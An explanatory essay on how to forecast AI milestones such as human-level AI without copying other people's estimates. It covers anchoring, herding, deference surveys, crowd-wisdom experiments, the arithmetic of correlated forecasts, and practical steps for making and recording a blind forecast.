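# How to forecast AI milestones independently of other people's estimates

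## What makes an AI forecast independent

A forecast of an AI milestone is independent to the extent that its author reached it from evidence and reasoning, without relying on anyone else's predicted date. A milestone is a defined capability or event in AI development, such as the first system that can do any job a person can do from home on a computer, or the first that matches the best human experts at nearly every mental task. Governments, companies and researchers plan around the dates of such milestones. Many people predict these dates, but most of them probably knew what others had predicted before they settled on their own.

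Nobody knows when a milestone will arrive, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of naming one. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which that chance is 10% and 90%.

*Broad timelines* (Toby Ord, 2026) reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is prominent among those who expect advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo's most likely year for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030. His 10th percentile is 2027 and his 90th is somewhere after 2050, because a milestone can be delayed by decades but cannot arrive in the past. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if its goals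 went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. The two forecasts seem to disagree if only their medians are quoted, but their distributions overlap for decades.

### Anchoring, herding, cascades and deference

Anchoring occurs when a number people have seen pulls their later estimates toward it, even if the number carries no information. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, adds that they had rigged the wheel to stop at either 10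 or 65. Subjects who saw 10 gave a median answer of 25%, and those who saw 65 gave 45%. The anchors differed by 55 points and the median answers by 20, so more than a third of the difference between the anchors carried over into the estimates. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Similarly, when people put a range around a best guess, they start from the guess and adjust too little. In most of the studies Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the true value fell outside people's 1st-to-99th percentile range about 30% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. If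 this carries over to AI, a forecaster who adopts somebody else's median may also put too narrow a range around it. But these subjects were guessing at facts and sums, some of them in seconds, and the size of the effect could be quite different for someone who has spent weeks working with a model of AI progress.

A published AI forecast is also usually informative, unlike the number on the wheel. Collins argues that following an informative number is not a bias. In one experiment he discusses, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate at predicting whether students would pass a class, then gave them test cases on which it was right 58% of the time. Collins thinks participants who followed the model into error were acting sensibly on what they had been told. In a second experiment, whatever made people less likely to follow a wrong recommendation also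 made them less likely to follow a right one. This is a drawback of independence, since a forecaster who never looks at other people's estimates loses whatever those people know. A forecaster can avoid that loss by writing down an independent forecast first, keeping it separate, and then looking at other people's numbers.

Herding means that forecasters move their estimates towards those of other forecasters, sometimes just because they don't want to be wrong alone. Unlike anchoring, it can't be caused by a random number. An information cascade is a chain in which each person relies on earlier people's conclusions, so that many opinions rest on little evidence. It can happen even when everyone is careful and honest. Suppose that a researcher spends a year on a forecasting model and publishes a median of 2035. A colleague reads it, finds it sensible and says 2034. A columnist talks to both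 and writes that experts expect the mid-2030s. Someone who comes across all three will think that three sources agree, but they all rely on the same research and share any mistake in it.

Deference is adopting someone else's estimate because you trust them, without having checked their reasons. It is often the right thing to do, since most people have no time to study AI progress. In his 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke asks only that people disclose it ("timelines" here means forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive). Someone who says "median 2040" sounds as if they formed the estimate themselves, while someone who says "I'm going with Cotra's number because she has thought about it most" makes clear that they are adding no new evidence.

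Deferring also takes more judgement than it seems to. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) points out that deferring to superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, gives weight to track record, while deferring to the heads of AI companies gives weight to inside information. In the post's words, "There exists no neutral deferring." It also suggests, half-jokingly, assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

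Forecasters also depend on other people when they reject a view because of who holds it. A reader of Clarke's post calls this anti-deference. For example, if Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, says that current systems can't lead to general intelligence, people who dislike his views may become more confident that it is close, simply because the denial came from him.

### What a forecaster may borrow

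An independent impression is what someone would believe from their own assessment of the evidence, giving no weight to the fact that others hold a view. An all-things-considered view is what they believe after also giving some weight to other people's views. *Independent impression*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where a commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted word for people's opinions before they factored in those of others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested "independent impression".

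In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed a stricter version of the distinction, in which people would keep a separate account of impressions based only on evidence they had verified themselves. The economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but asked whether something he had just looked up in an encyclopedia would count as his impression or his belief. The strict version would be unworkable for AI, because no forecaster can personally rerun every test or count the world's chips. The looser definition excludes only the weight given to the fact that somebody believes something.

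In practice the two views can be similar. A commenter on Ord's essay gives about a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The commenter says these numbers are near the non-deferring view, and states them to avoid deference cascades. Including deference makes the distribution a bit wider and the median somewhat later. The commenter also admits that the two views are never completely separate, since the "own" view grew out of conversations with many people. It makes sense to report the independent impression, labelled as such, but to act on the all-things-considered view, because a person making a decision such as choosing a career has no reason to ignore what other people know.

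An independent forecaster can use other people's measurements and arguments, but not their estimates. A test score, the price of a chip or the number of hours a task takes a skilled worker is a fact about the world, whoever recorded it. An argument, for instance that progress will slow once the supply of training text runs out, is acceptable because the forecaster can examine the reasoning and reject it. The method excludes estimates such as "median 2033", and any other verdict the forecaster accepts because of who gave it. If a researcher abandons her forecast, the scores she recorded and the strength of her argument don't change, but anyone who took her median on trust no longer has a reason to believe it.

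People tend to hear arguments and estimates together. Another reader of Clarke's post describes hearing that AI is some number of years away for certain technical reasons. The listener believes they were persuaded by the reasons, but mostly used them as an excuse to accept the number. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments they knew. One remedy is to set the number aside and try to work out a date from the reasons alone, since a forecaster who can't do this is relying on the speaker's estimate.

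### Who relies on whom

AI forecasting is unusually exposed to these problems because nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until it arrives or clearly fails to, and few people build their own models of when it will. In 2022, Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's dates as independent impressions when all the knowledge came from the same few people (he used ten as an illustrative number). He worried that the community would think the question more settled than it was because its members kept hearing the same views, and that groups of friends would converge on a date for no good reason.

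In a reply, one reader recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen acquaintances expected AI to reach a certain threshold imminently. They had heard this from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from other smart people, and the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. A belief that spreads this way can be true, but the acquaintances' agreement still reflected only one person's judgement.

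Clarke then asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites with long-running discussions of AI risk, whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users answered. Clarke (2023) reports in *Deference on AI timelines* that two answers were each at least twice as common as any other. One was "inside view", meaning the respondent's own independent impression. The other was Ajeya Cotra, who had built a well-known model that derives a date from trends in computing power. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but hardly affected the overall pattern.

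Counting names overstates the variety, because some of these people reason from similar assumptions. Clarke therefore also grouped them, putting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's model in a cluster he named after the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Three of the five most-named people are in the Open Philanthropy cluster, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

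Clarke lists several weaknesses in the survey. The respondents were volunteers, they ranked their sources without saying how much weight each one got, and they had no shared rule for how much checking makes a deferred view independent. He also suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones. He was surprised by how many people answered "inside view" and wondered whether they did so because having one is cool. A commenter suggested that the honest title might be "Who do people claim to defer to?" So people probably deferred more than they reported, though we can't tell from the survey how much more.

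The answers also date from the month before ChatGPT came out, so the ranking is now out of date. Cotra has since said that she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, whose staff work hands-on with frontier models.

Published forecasts, like individual opinions, may be copied from one another. By early 2024, most of the recent medians from surveys, forecasting platforms and formal models fell within a few decades of one another. Several methods may have converged on the truth, but some of the later medians could also be repeats of earlier ones. Members of the public who answer a poll may have heard the heads of AI companies on the news, and researchers who answer a survey may have looked at a forecasting site. A reader who sees only the medians cannot tell which ones are repeats.

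Evidence since then is patchier than Clarke's survey and mostly indirect. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI able to automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, they gave a median answer of 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. That range shows how much the respondents' medians differed, not how uncertain each respondent was. A commenter contrasts the results with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the middle half of the medians for full automation ran from around 2045 to after 2120.

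Copying or selection could explain why the summit answers are so close together. One critic complained of an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people who already share a cluster of ideas, give them memos by the central figures behind those ideas, and then poll them. He was mainly criticising the survey's findings about priorities, and the organiser replied that many attendees had probably responded before they engaged with the memos. Another reader noted that people who think AI is far off rarely become AI safety leaders, which would narrow the range of answers even if nobody copied. The two questions were also worded differently, and AI had progressed for more than two years between them. Attendees may still have copied other people's estimates, but the organisers did not ask whom they relied on.

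Sometimes the overlap between forecasts is easy to see. A participant in the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits to having been "very influenced by whoever I have talked with most recently". *AI 2027* has several authors, one of whom explains in the discussion under Ord's essay that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, that the scenario was meant to represent his view, and that the others found it plausible enough to help. A casual reader might wrongly count this as several people expecting 2027. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, mentions that Eli Lifland, who worked on a forecast for *AI 2027*, is also one of the leaders of Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose numbers people often cite as a separate source. Averaging the two forecasts counts some of Lifland's judgement twice.

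## What copying does to a group of forecasts

Counting part of one person's judgement twice does little damage to an average of two forecasts. It does more damage when dozens of published dates rely on the same few people, and simple arithmetic helps work out how much.

### Why agreement can grow while accuracy stays the same

Suppose three people, working separately, forecast 2030, 2040 and 2050 for a milestone that will arrive in 2035. Their mean forecast is 2040, which is five years too late. Forecasters often square errors so that large misses count for more, and the squared error of this mean is 25. The individual squared errors are 25, 25 and 225, which average 91.7. The group's squared error is much lower than this average because its members disagreed. Their estimates lie 10, 0 and 10 years from the group mean, which gives a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of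 66.7, and 91.7 − 66.7 = 25.

The same subtraction works for any set of estimates:

squared error of the group mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The average squared error of a group's forecasts equals the variance of the forecasts plus the squared error of their mean. This is because each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group mean, plus the difference between the group mean and the true date. Squaring that sum and averaging over the group gives the variance, the squared error of the mean, and a term that multiplies the two differences together. The last term is zero because the differences between a set of numbers and their mean cancel out. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) calls this result the diversity prediction theorem, a name from a book by Scott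 Page.

Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the theorem does not require the estimates to be independent. However much people copy one another, the squared error of their mean is never larger than their average squared error. In an early example that Becker mentions, a researcher named Klugman asked soldiers in 1944 when they expected an armistice in the Second World War, and the mean answer was more accurate than 85% of the individual ones.

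Now suppose that the three forecasters compare notes and settle on 2038, 2040 and 2042. The average individual squared error falls to 27.7 and the variance to 2.7, so the squared error of the group's average forecast is still 27.7 − 2.7 = 25. The individual forecasts are much more accurate on average, but the group's forecast is as wrong as before. Anyone who sees only the final estimates will find them within four years of one another and may think the question is nearly settled. The original estimates would have been more informative because their range included 2035.

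The mean didn't change in this example because the early and late forecasters moved by the same amount. In practice, people publish one after another, and whoever goes first has more influence. Suppose the forecaster who privately thinks 2050 publishes first. The second privately thinks 2030, but gives half the weight to the public estimate and publishes 2040. The third privately thinks 2040, gives half the weight to the public mean of 2045, and publishes 2042.5. The group mean is about 2044, nine years late, and the first forecaster's judgement has 62.5% of the weight instead of a third. If the forecasters had published in the order 2030, 2040, 2050, the mean would have been 2035.4, which is almost exactly right, but only by luck.

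### How many independent forecasts a group is worth

Copying also makes a large group less informative than its size suggests. The effective number of forecasts is the number of fully independent forecasts that would be as informative as the group. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, gave a formula for it when every pair of forecasts has the same error correlation:

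effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasts and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. If ρ = 0, you can't predict one forecaster's error from another's, and if ρ = 1, they all make the same error.

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each forecast's error has variance σ², the error of the mean of n independent forecasts has variance σ²/n, because the errors partly cancel out. Errors with correlation ρ cancel less, and the variance of their mean is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent forecasts whose mean would have the same variance.

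Twenty forecasts with a correlation ρ of 0.5 are therefore worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Error correlation ρ | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

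Nobody knows which row describes AI forecasts, because measuring ρ requires a record of past errors and the major milestones haven't happened yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in forecasting crowds and reports a correlation of 0.77 among three language models. Professional AI forecasters read the same posts and often know each other, so their correlation could easily be above the usual human range. Even at 0.3, a hundred forecasts provide only slightly more information than three independent ones.

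The formula assumes that all the forecasts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, that errors are zero on average, and that the forecasts are combined with a simple mean. Correlations in real groups are less uniform. Suppose one researcher in a group of twenty estimates a date, fourteen others copy it, and the remaining five work alone. A simple mean gives the copied date 75% of the weight and is equivalent to only 1.7 independent forecasts. Someone who knew about the copying could count the fifteen matching forecasts as one and average the six separate judgements, which would be equivalent to six independent forecasts. This is a practical argument for Clarke's request that people disclose whom they defer to.

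Errors can also be correlated when nobody has copied anyone. Suppose everyone extrapolates the same trend in AI progress just before it slows down, so that their forecasts are eight years too early on average, with a standard deviation of ten years from individual quirks. A single forecaster's typical (root-mean-square) error is then 12.8 years. The mean of twenty such forecasters, none of whom has read the others' work, has a typical error of 8.3 years, and the mean of a thousand has one of 8.0. Averaging independent forecasts reduces the error from individual quirks but not the eight-year error they share.

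When forecasters influence each other, an error they share becomes harder to notice. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, when members of a biased crowd see each other's estimates, those estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value. Keeping the estimates private prevents the extra clustering, but finding the bias takes someone with different evidence or a different method.

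### What happened when people saw one another's estimates

Lorenz and colleagues tested how people react to other people's estimates with 144 students in Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006 (198). The students gave five estimates in a row for each question and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between estimates, they saw nothing on two of the questions, the group's average on two others, and everyone's answers on the remaining two. Which questions fell under each condition varied by group.

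When students saw other people's estimates, the variance of their own estimates fell sharply, but the group's error fell only slightly and not by a statistically significant amount. When Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's twelve estimates by size, the true answer was about one place further from the middle than in groups that had seen no one else's estimates. The students also became more confident relative to those who had worked alone. If AI forecasters react in the same way, they will feel surer of a date after hearing it from colleagues, even when the colleagues have added no evidence.

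Lorenz and colleagues measured all the errors on a logarithmic scale because many students got the order of magnitude wrong. The true population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses raised the average first guess to 2,644. The geometric mean, which is the average on a logarithmic scale, was 132. The difference between the two averages may also explain the slight fall in error. The geometric mean happened to start too low on all six questions, so it moved closer to the truth when students adjusted their guesses toward the inflated average they were shown.

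Recalling a crime statistic is also quite different from forecasting. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied forecasts on Estimize, a website where financial analysts, students and other members of the public predict companies' quarterly earnings per share. They began with 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015, and used the site's logs to see who had looked at other users' forecasts before entering their own. Users who had looked were individually more accurate, by about 0.7 cents a share. But when each group's forecasts for the same announcement were averaged, the average from users who hadn't looked was more accurate 59% of the time.

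Users had chosen whether to look at other people's forecasts, and those who looked may have known less to begin with. So in 2015 Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize. For randomly selected companies, the site hid other people's forecasts from randomly selected users until they had entered their own. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with one that a user with full access made within 24 hours. The blind forecasts were again individually worse, by about 0.2 cents. But they were more varied, and their average was closer to the actual earnings than the average of the other forecasts in 62 of 103 announcements. A fair coin tossed 103 times gives 62 or more heads only about 2% of the time, so this is decent but not overwhelming evidence that hiding the forecasts helped.

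In a pilot covering 13 companies, blind users could revise their forecasts once they had seen everybody else's. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and tied for one. Most of the differences were tiny. For Apple, where 133 people took part, the average missed by 7.44 cents before the revisions and by 7.45 cents after them. The largest difference was for Gilead, a drug company, where the revised average was almost three cents better. When Da and Huang's figures are added up, the blind averages were better by a total of about 3.2 cents for the ten companies and worse by about the same total for the two. Hiding other people's forecasts made the average more accurate for most of the companies, but it didn't reduce the total error across all 13.

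Estimize was convinced anyway, and in November 2015 it began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone at first. For the same set of stocks, its average beat the Wall Street analysts' average 56.7% of the time before the experiments and 64.1% of the time after the switch. Something else could have changed in the meantime, although comparing Estimize with Wall Street allows for quarters that were unusually hard to predict. The blind users could still see the Wall Street average, so Da and Huang measured the effect of hiding peers' forecasts while leaving people another prominent number to start from.

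Seeing the consensus can make each forecaster more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Da and Huang assume that a forecaster has some private evidence and can also see the consensus. The forecaster's most accurate estimate is then a weighted average of the two, with more weight on whichever is more reliable, so relying on the consensus is sensible for someone who only wants to be right. But the consensus already includes earlier users' evidence. When everybody relies on it, the new average counts that evidence again and gives less weight to what an employee or customer of the company knew. In the subtraction above, individual errors fall, but the variance falls by more, so the group's error rises.

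Some users also had more influence than others. Da and Huang ranked users' influence by who looked at whose forecasts, using the method Google developed to rank web pages. The influential users were not more accurate, but people put less weight on their own information when an influential user had already posted, and the final average moved toward that user's forecast. When the influential user was wrong, later forecasts did not correct the error.

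### When influence helps

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that some groups became more accurate when their members saw each other's answers. Online groups of 40 people had a minute to estimate something from a picture, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of people wearing hats. Everyone first answered alone, then had two rounds of seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to and revising their own.

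In the decentralised groups, each person was connected to four others, so nobody had more influence than anyone else. In the centralised groups, one person was connected to all 39 others, who could see only that person's answer. Becker and colleagues ran 13 trials with each arrangement, plus eight control groups whose members revised their answers without seeing anybody else's.

Becker and colleagues measured spread and error in standard deviations of people's initial answers. In the decentralised groups, the spread fell from 0.96 to 0.55, as one would expect from Lorenz and colleagues' experiment. But the error of the group mean also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62, and did so in 12 of the 13 trials. Becker and colleagues report that the centralised groups' estimates were as likely to get worse as better, depending on how accurate the central person was.

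Suppose everyone in a group of 40 moves halfway towards the answer they see. After one revision in a centralised group, the central person's first guess has half the weight in the group mean, and the other 39 people share the rest. In a decentralised group, each person's first guess still counts for one fortieth, so the individual answers move closer together but the mean doesn't change.

So equal influence should leave the mean unchanged, and the improvement must have come from something else. Becker found that people who were more accurate to begin with revised their answers less, and influence helps a group if its members tend to behave this way. In the earlier example, the true date is 2035 and the three forecasters see their mean of 2040. If the one who said 2030 moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 2031, and the one who said 2050 moves halfway, to 2045, the mean improves to 2038.7.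 If instead the one who said 2030 moves halfway, to 2035, and the one who said 2050 moves a tenth of the way, to 2049, the mean worsens to 2041.3.

That may be common when people count hats in a photograph, since those who counted carefully know they did, but it is less obvious in forecasting. When Becker repeated the experiment with financial forecasts, the individuals became more accurate but the groups did not. Each group seemed to converge on the mean of its original estimates, as it would if accurate and inaccurate people were equally willing to revise their estimates. Becker acknowledges that the groups may have improved by too little to detect.

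These experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Everyone in Lorenz and colleagues' groups saw the same information about everyone else, so nobody had special influence, and the group's error hardly changed. Estimize users published in sequence and paid more attention to some people than others, so early and prominent mistakes carried through to the average. This is why Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, treats centralisation as the key property of a network.

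Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) think centralisation is only part of the explanation. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, they reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how people's estimates are distributed before they see anyone else's. This could matter for AI forecasts because a few very late dates can pull the mean far beyond the median. For example, forecasts of 2030, 2032, 2034, 2040 and 2074 have a median of 2034 and a mean of 2042. If everybody sees the mean and moves halfway towards it, the median becomes 2038. That is more accurate if the milestone arrives in 2045 but less accurate if it arrives in 2032, and nobody can know the date in advance.

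It may also matter whether people share arguments or only numbers. Becker describes an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) in which small groups that talked produced better estimates than large groups of people who worked alone. The participants' reports suggested that giving explicit arguments was important to this result. A listener can't tell from a number alone whether the speaker has noticed something new. But Navajas and colleagues did not compare their groups with people who exchanged only numbers, so the benefit might not have come from the arguments.

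Participants in these experiments estimated quantities that somebody already knew, or earnings that companies would soon announce, rather than the dates of AI milestones. An AI forecaster may think about a date for months, which could make a stray number less influential. But the conditions under which influence helped seem to be mostly missing from AI forecasting. Influence on AI timelines was far from equal in Clarke's survey, and long-range forecasts get so little feedback that there's no good reason to expect the most stubborn forecasters to be the most accurate. Researchers could directly test the effect of copying on forecasts of a near-term milestone. They could ask several hundred people when an AI system will reach a certain score on a certain test, show the existing median to a randomly chosen half of them, and compare each half's average with the actual date once it's known.

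## Fixing the question and controlling what the forecaster sees

Copied forecasts add little information, so a forecaster who wants to contribute something new has to keep other people's dates from influencing their own. Much of this work comes before any modelling. The forecaster defines the event being forecast, decides what to read, and writes down an answer before looking at anyone else's. The evidence for some of these steps is thin, but there is better evidence that the question matters. In surveys about AI, changes in the wording or the form of the answer have coincided with differences of decades in the forecasts.

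### Defining the milestone

"Human-level AI" is a poor milestone because people could disagree about whether it has arrived. A usable milestone needs an exact event, a source that will settle whether it has happened, and a rule for dating it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of test environments for AI forecasting agents, includes instructions that begin with such details because "a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning".

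Suppose the milestone is an AI system that can do a month of a software engineer's work. The written question might require one system to complete at least half of a fixed set of 50 projects that each took an experienced engineer about 160 hours. The system must work without human help after the initial instructions and cost less than the engineer's pay. An outside testing group must publish the result, and the date of the test counts as the date of the milestone. The forecaster should also name a substitute test in case the group closes, which could easily happen within ten or twenty years.

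A milestone can be defined by when a system could be built or by when one is built. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. They called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory chose to. This meant the researchers didn't have to guess about business decisions, but nobody can observe what a laboratory could have built. Someone who cares about feasibility can forecast both it and an observable event. The event will usually come later, but other people can score the forecast of it.

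The forecaster should quote a milestone's full definition next to its date, because short labels change meaning as people repeat them. Grace and colleagues define "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports their result but describes the milestone as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That milestone is much easier to reach, so anyone who took the date from the review would attach it to the wrong event.

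AI Impacts, which runs this survey, looks for misunderstandings by asking trial respondents to say aloud what they think each question means, according to its *FAQ* (2025). A lone forecaster can do the same with one colleague, who reads the milestone and describes one achievement that would barely count and another that would barely fall short. If the forecaster disagrees about either, the definition needs more work.

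### Choosing what to read

The forecaster can read test scores, chip prices, spending figures, records of how long tasks take people, and the methods and results of technical papers. Until they have finished, they should not read other people's forecasts, the medians on forecasting platforms, or any article or summary that quotes them. The same document often contains both kinds of material. For example, a paper may report that some quantity has doubled every seven months and then extend that trend to a predicted date. The simplest solution is to have a colleague copy the measurements without the predicted dates.

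A survey can easily show people earlier forecasts by accident. AI Impacts writes to researchers individually and keeps its invitation vague, so that people's views about risk won't affect whether they take part. But the invitation also links to past surveys, and in 2023 one of the links led to the abstract of the 2016 survey, which gives forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. Nobody knows how many people followed the link before answering, but those who did may have had the earlier forecasts in mind when they gave their own.

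A date from an AI assistant isn't blind to other people's estimates either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models without web access one of AI Impacts' questions, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question. The models referred to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Reasoning for longer hardly changed the models' estimates, so telling an assistant to think harder would probably not help.

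Kauk asked about a risk, not a date, but published dates for advanced AI are also easy to find in the text that models learn from. A forecaster should therefore leave an assistant's date until later, just like the median on a forecasting platform. The assistant can still look up measurements, preferably with someone else checking its summaries for stray predictions.

### Forecasting when the famous dates are familiar

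Nearly everyone who wants to forecast AI has already heard a prediction about it. If the dates they heard influenced them as strongly as a wheel of fortune's numbers influenced Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, someone who had heard 2030 would forecast a date about 11 years earlier than an otherwise identical forecaster who had heard 2060. The real effect may be much smaller, but forecasters can't rely on trying harder to remove it, since paying those subjects for accuracy didn't reduce theirs.

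The first step is an exposure log, in which the forecaster lists every estimate they remember for the milestone or anything close to it, where it came from, and how much they trusted the source. The log lets readers judge how independent the forecast is, much as Clarke wanted people to say whom they defer to. If the log contains three estimates ranging from 2028 to 2031 and the forecast is 2030, readers have reason to suspect that it isn't independent. Writing the estimates down probably doesn't reduce their influence on the forecaster, and it might even refresh the forecaster's memory of them.

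It also helps to start from a calculated number instead of someone else's estimate. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) instructs an AI forecasting agent to compute a starting probability from a quantitative model where one applies, use the result as its "primary anchor", and state the method, data and key assumptions. People may need some number to start from, but they can choose one whose origin they can trace. The calculated number can still be wrong, and a forecaster can choose assumptions that lead back to a famous date.

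The forecaster can also approach the date from both ends. They start at 2028, ask whether the milestone is more likely than not to have arrived by then, and move later a year at a time until the answer is yes. A week later, they start at 2080 and move earlier until the answer is no. Suppose they end at 2034 and 2049. If people adjust too little from their starting point, the forecaster stopped too soon both times, and their evidence supports a date in between. The 15-year gap also gives a rough idea of how much the starting point matters. This check is informal, and it fails if the forecaster remembers the earlier answer and aims for it.

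If the judgement is important enough, the forecaster can give the definition and the permitted material to someone who doesn't follow AI forecasts and ask for a separate estimate. This person will know less about AI, so their estimate may be worse, but they can't repeat a median they have never heard. The forecaster should describe their own result as partly blind.

### Recording the blind forecast

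A blind forecast should include a date, the exact wording of the milestone, the main reasons and the exposure log. Sending it to a colleague makes it harder to change unnoticed later. The strongest evidence for recording forecasts this way comes from the Estimize experiment, which suggests that the practice mainly benefits whoever later combines the forecasts, rather than the forecaster. The forecaster can record a revised estimate after seeing other people's, as long as the original stays unchanged.

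It can be informative to record one forecast before building a model and compare it with another made afterwards. If the forecaster knows the famous dates, the early forecast is mostly intuition and may just repeat them. But someone who writes "2035" on the first day may accept a model that gives 2035 more readily than one that gives 2055, and spend less time looking for errors in the first. A forecaster who worries about this can skip the early forecast and keep only the exposure log.

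Giving the 10th and 90th percentiles before the median may help, because ranges built outward from a best guess tend to be too narrow. To find the 10th percentile, the forecaster imagines how the milestone could arrive surprisingly early, then picks the year by which they think it has a one in ten chance of having arrived. They can test the year by asking whether they would rather win a prize if the milestone arrives by then or if they draw the only red ball from a bag of ten. If they prefer to bet on the milestone, the year is too late. For the 90th percentile, they imagine what could cause long delays, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips or a skill that stops improving.

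The argument for estimating both ends of the range before the median is an inference from the errors people make. The first year a forecaster writes down could itself become an anchor, so a 10th percentile of 2028 could pull the median earlier. Starting with both ends at least makes these pulls act in opposite directions.

The next step is to argue for a different answer. Psychologists often recommend this as a remedy for anchoring, because people who see a number tend to think of reasons it might be right. A forecaster whose median is 2036 could spend half an hour each on the best case for 2029 and the best case for 2065, then change the forecast if they found something they had overlooked, and record the reason. Doing only one of these exercises could introduce a new bias. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some researchers thought about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among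 the last automatable, before estimating when machines could do all jobs. They gave far later dates than researchers who answered a similar question without this preparation. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through the examples may have contributed, though they also offer several other explanations.

### Question formats in the AI Impacts surveys

The gap between forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor" is one of the largest on record in AI forecasting. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when the first would be feasible, and their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another 774 about the second, defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Respondents were randomly assigned one question or the other, so differences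 between the two groups are unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years.

The order of the dates is strange because an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some people asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Only the question about occupations followed questions on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Some respondents may also have thought about physical work only when they read "occupations", or estimated when machines would be adopted, although the question told them to think about feasibility.

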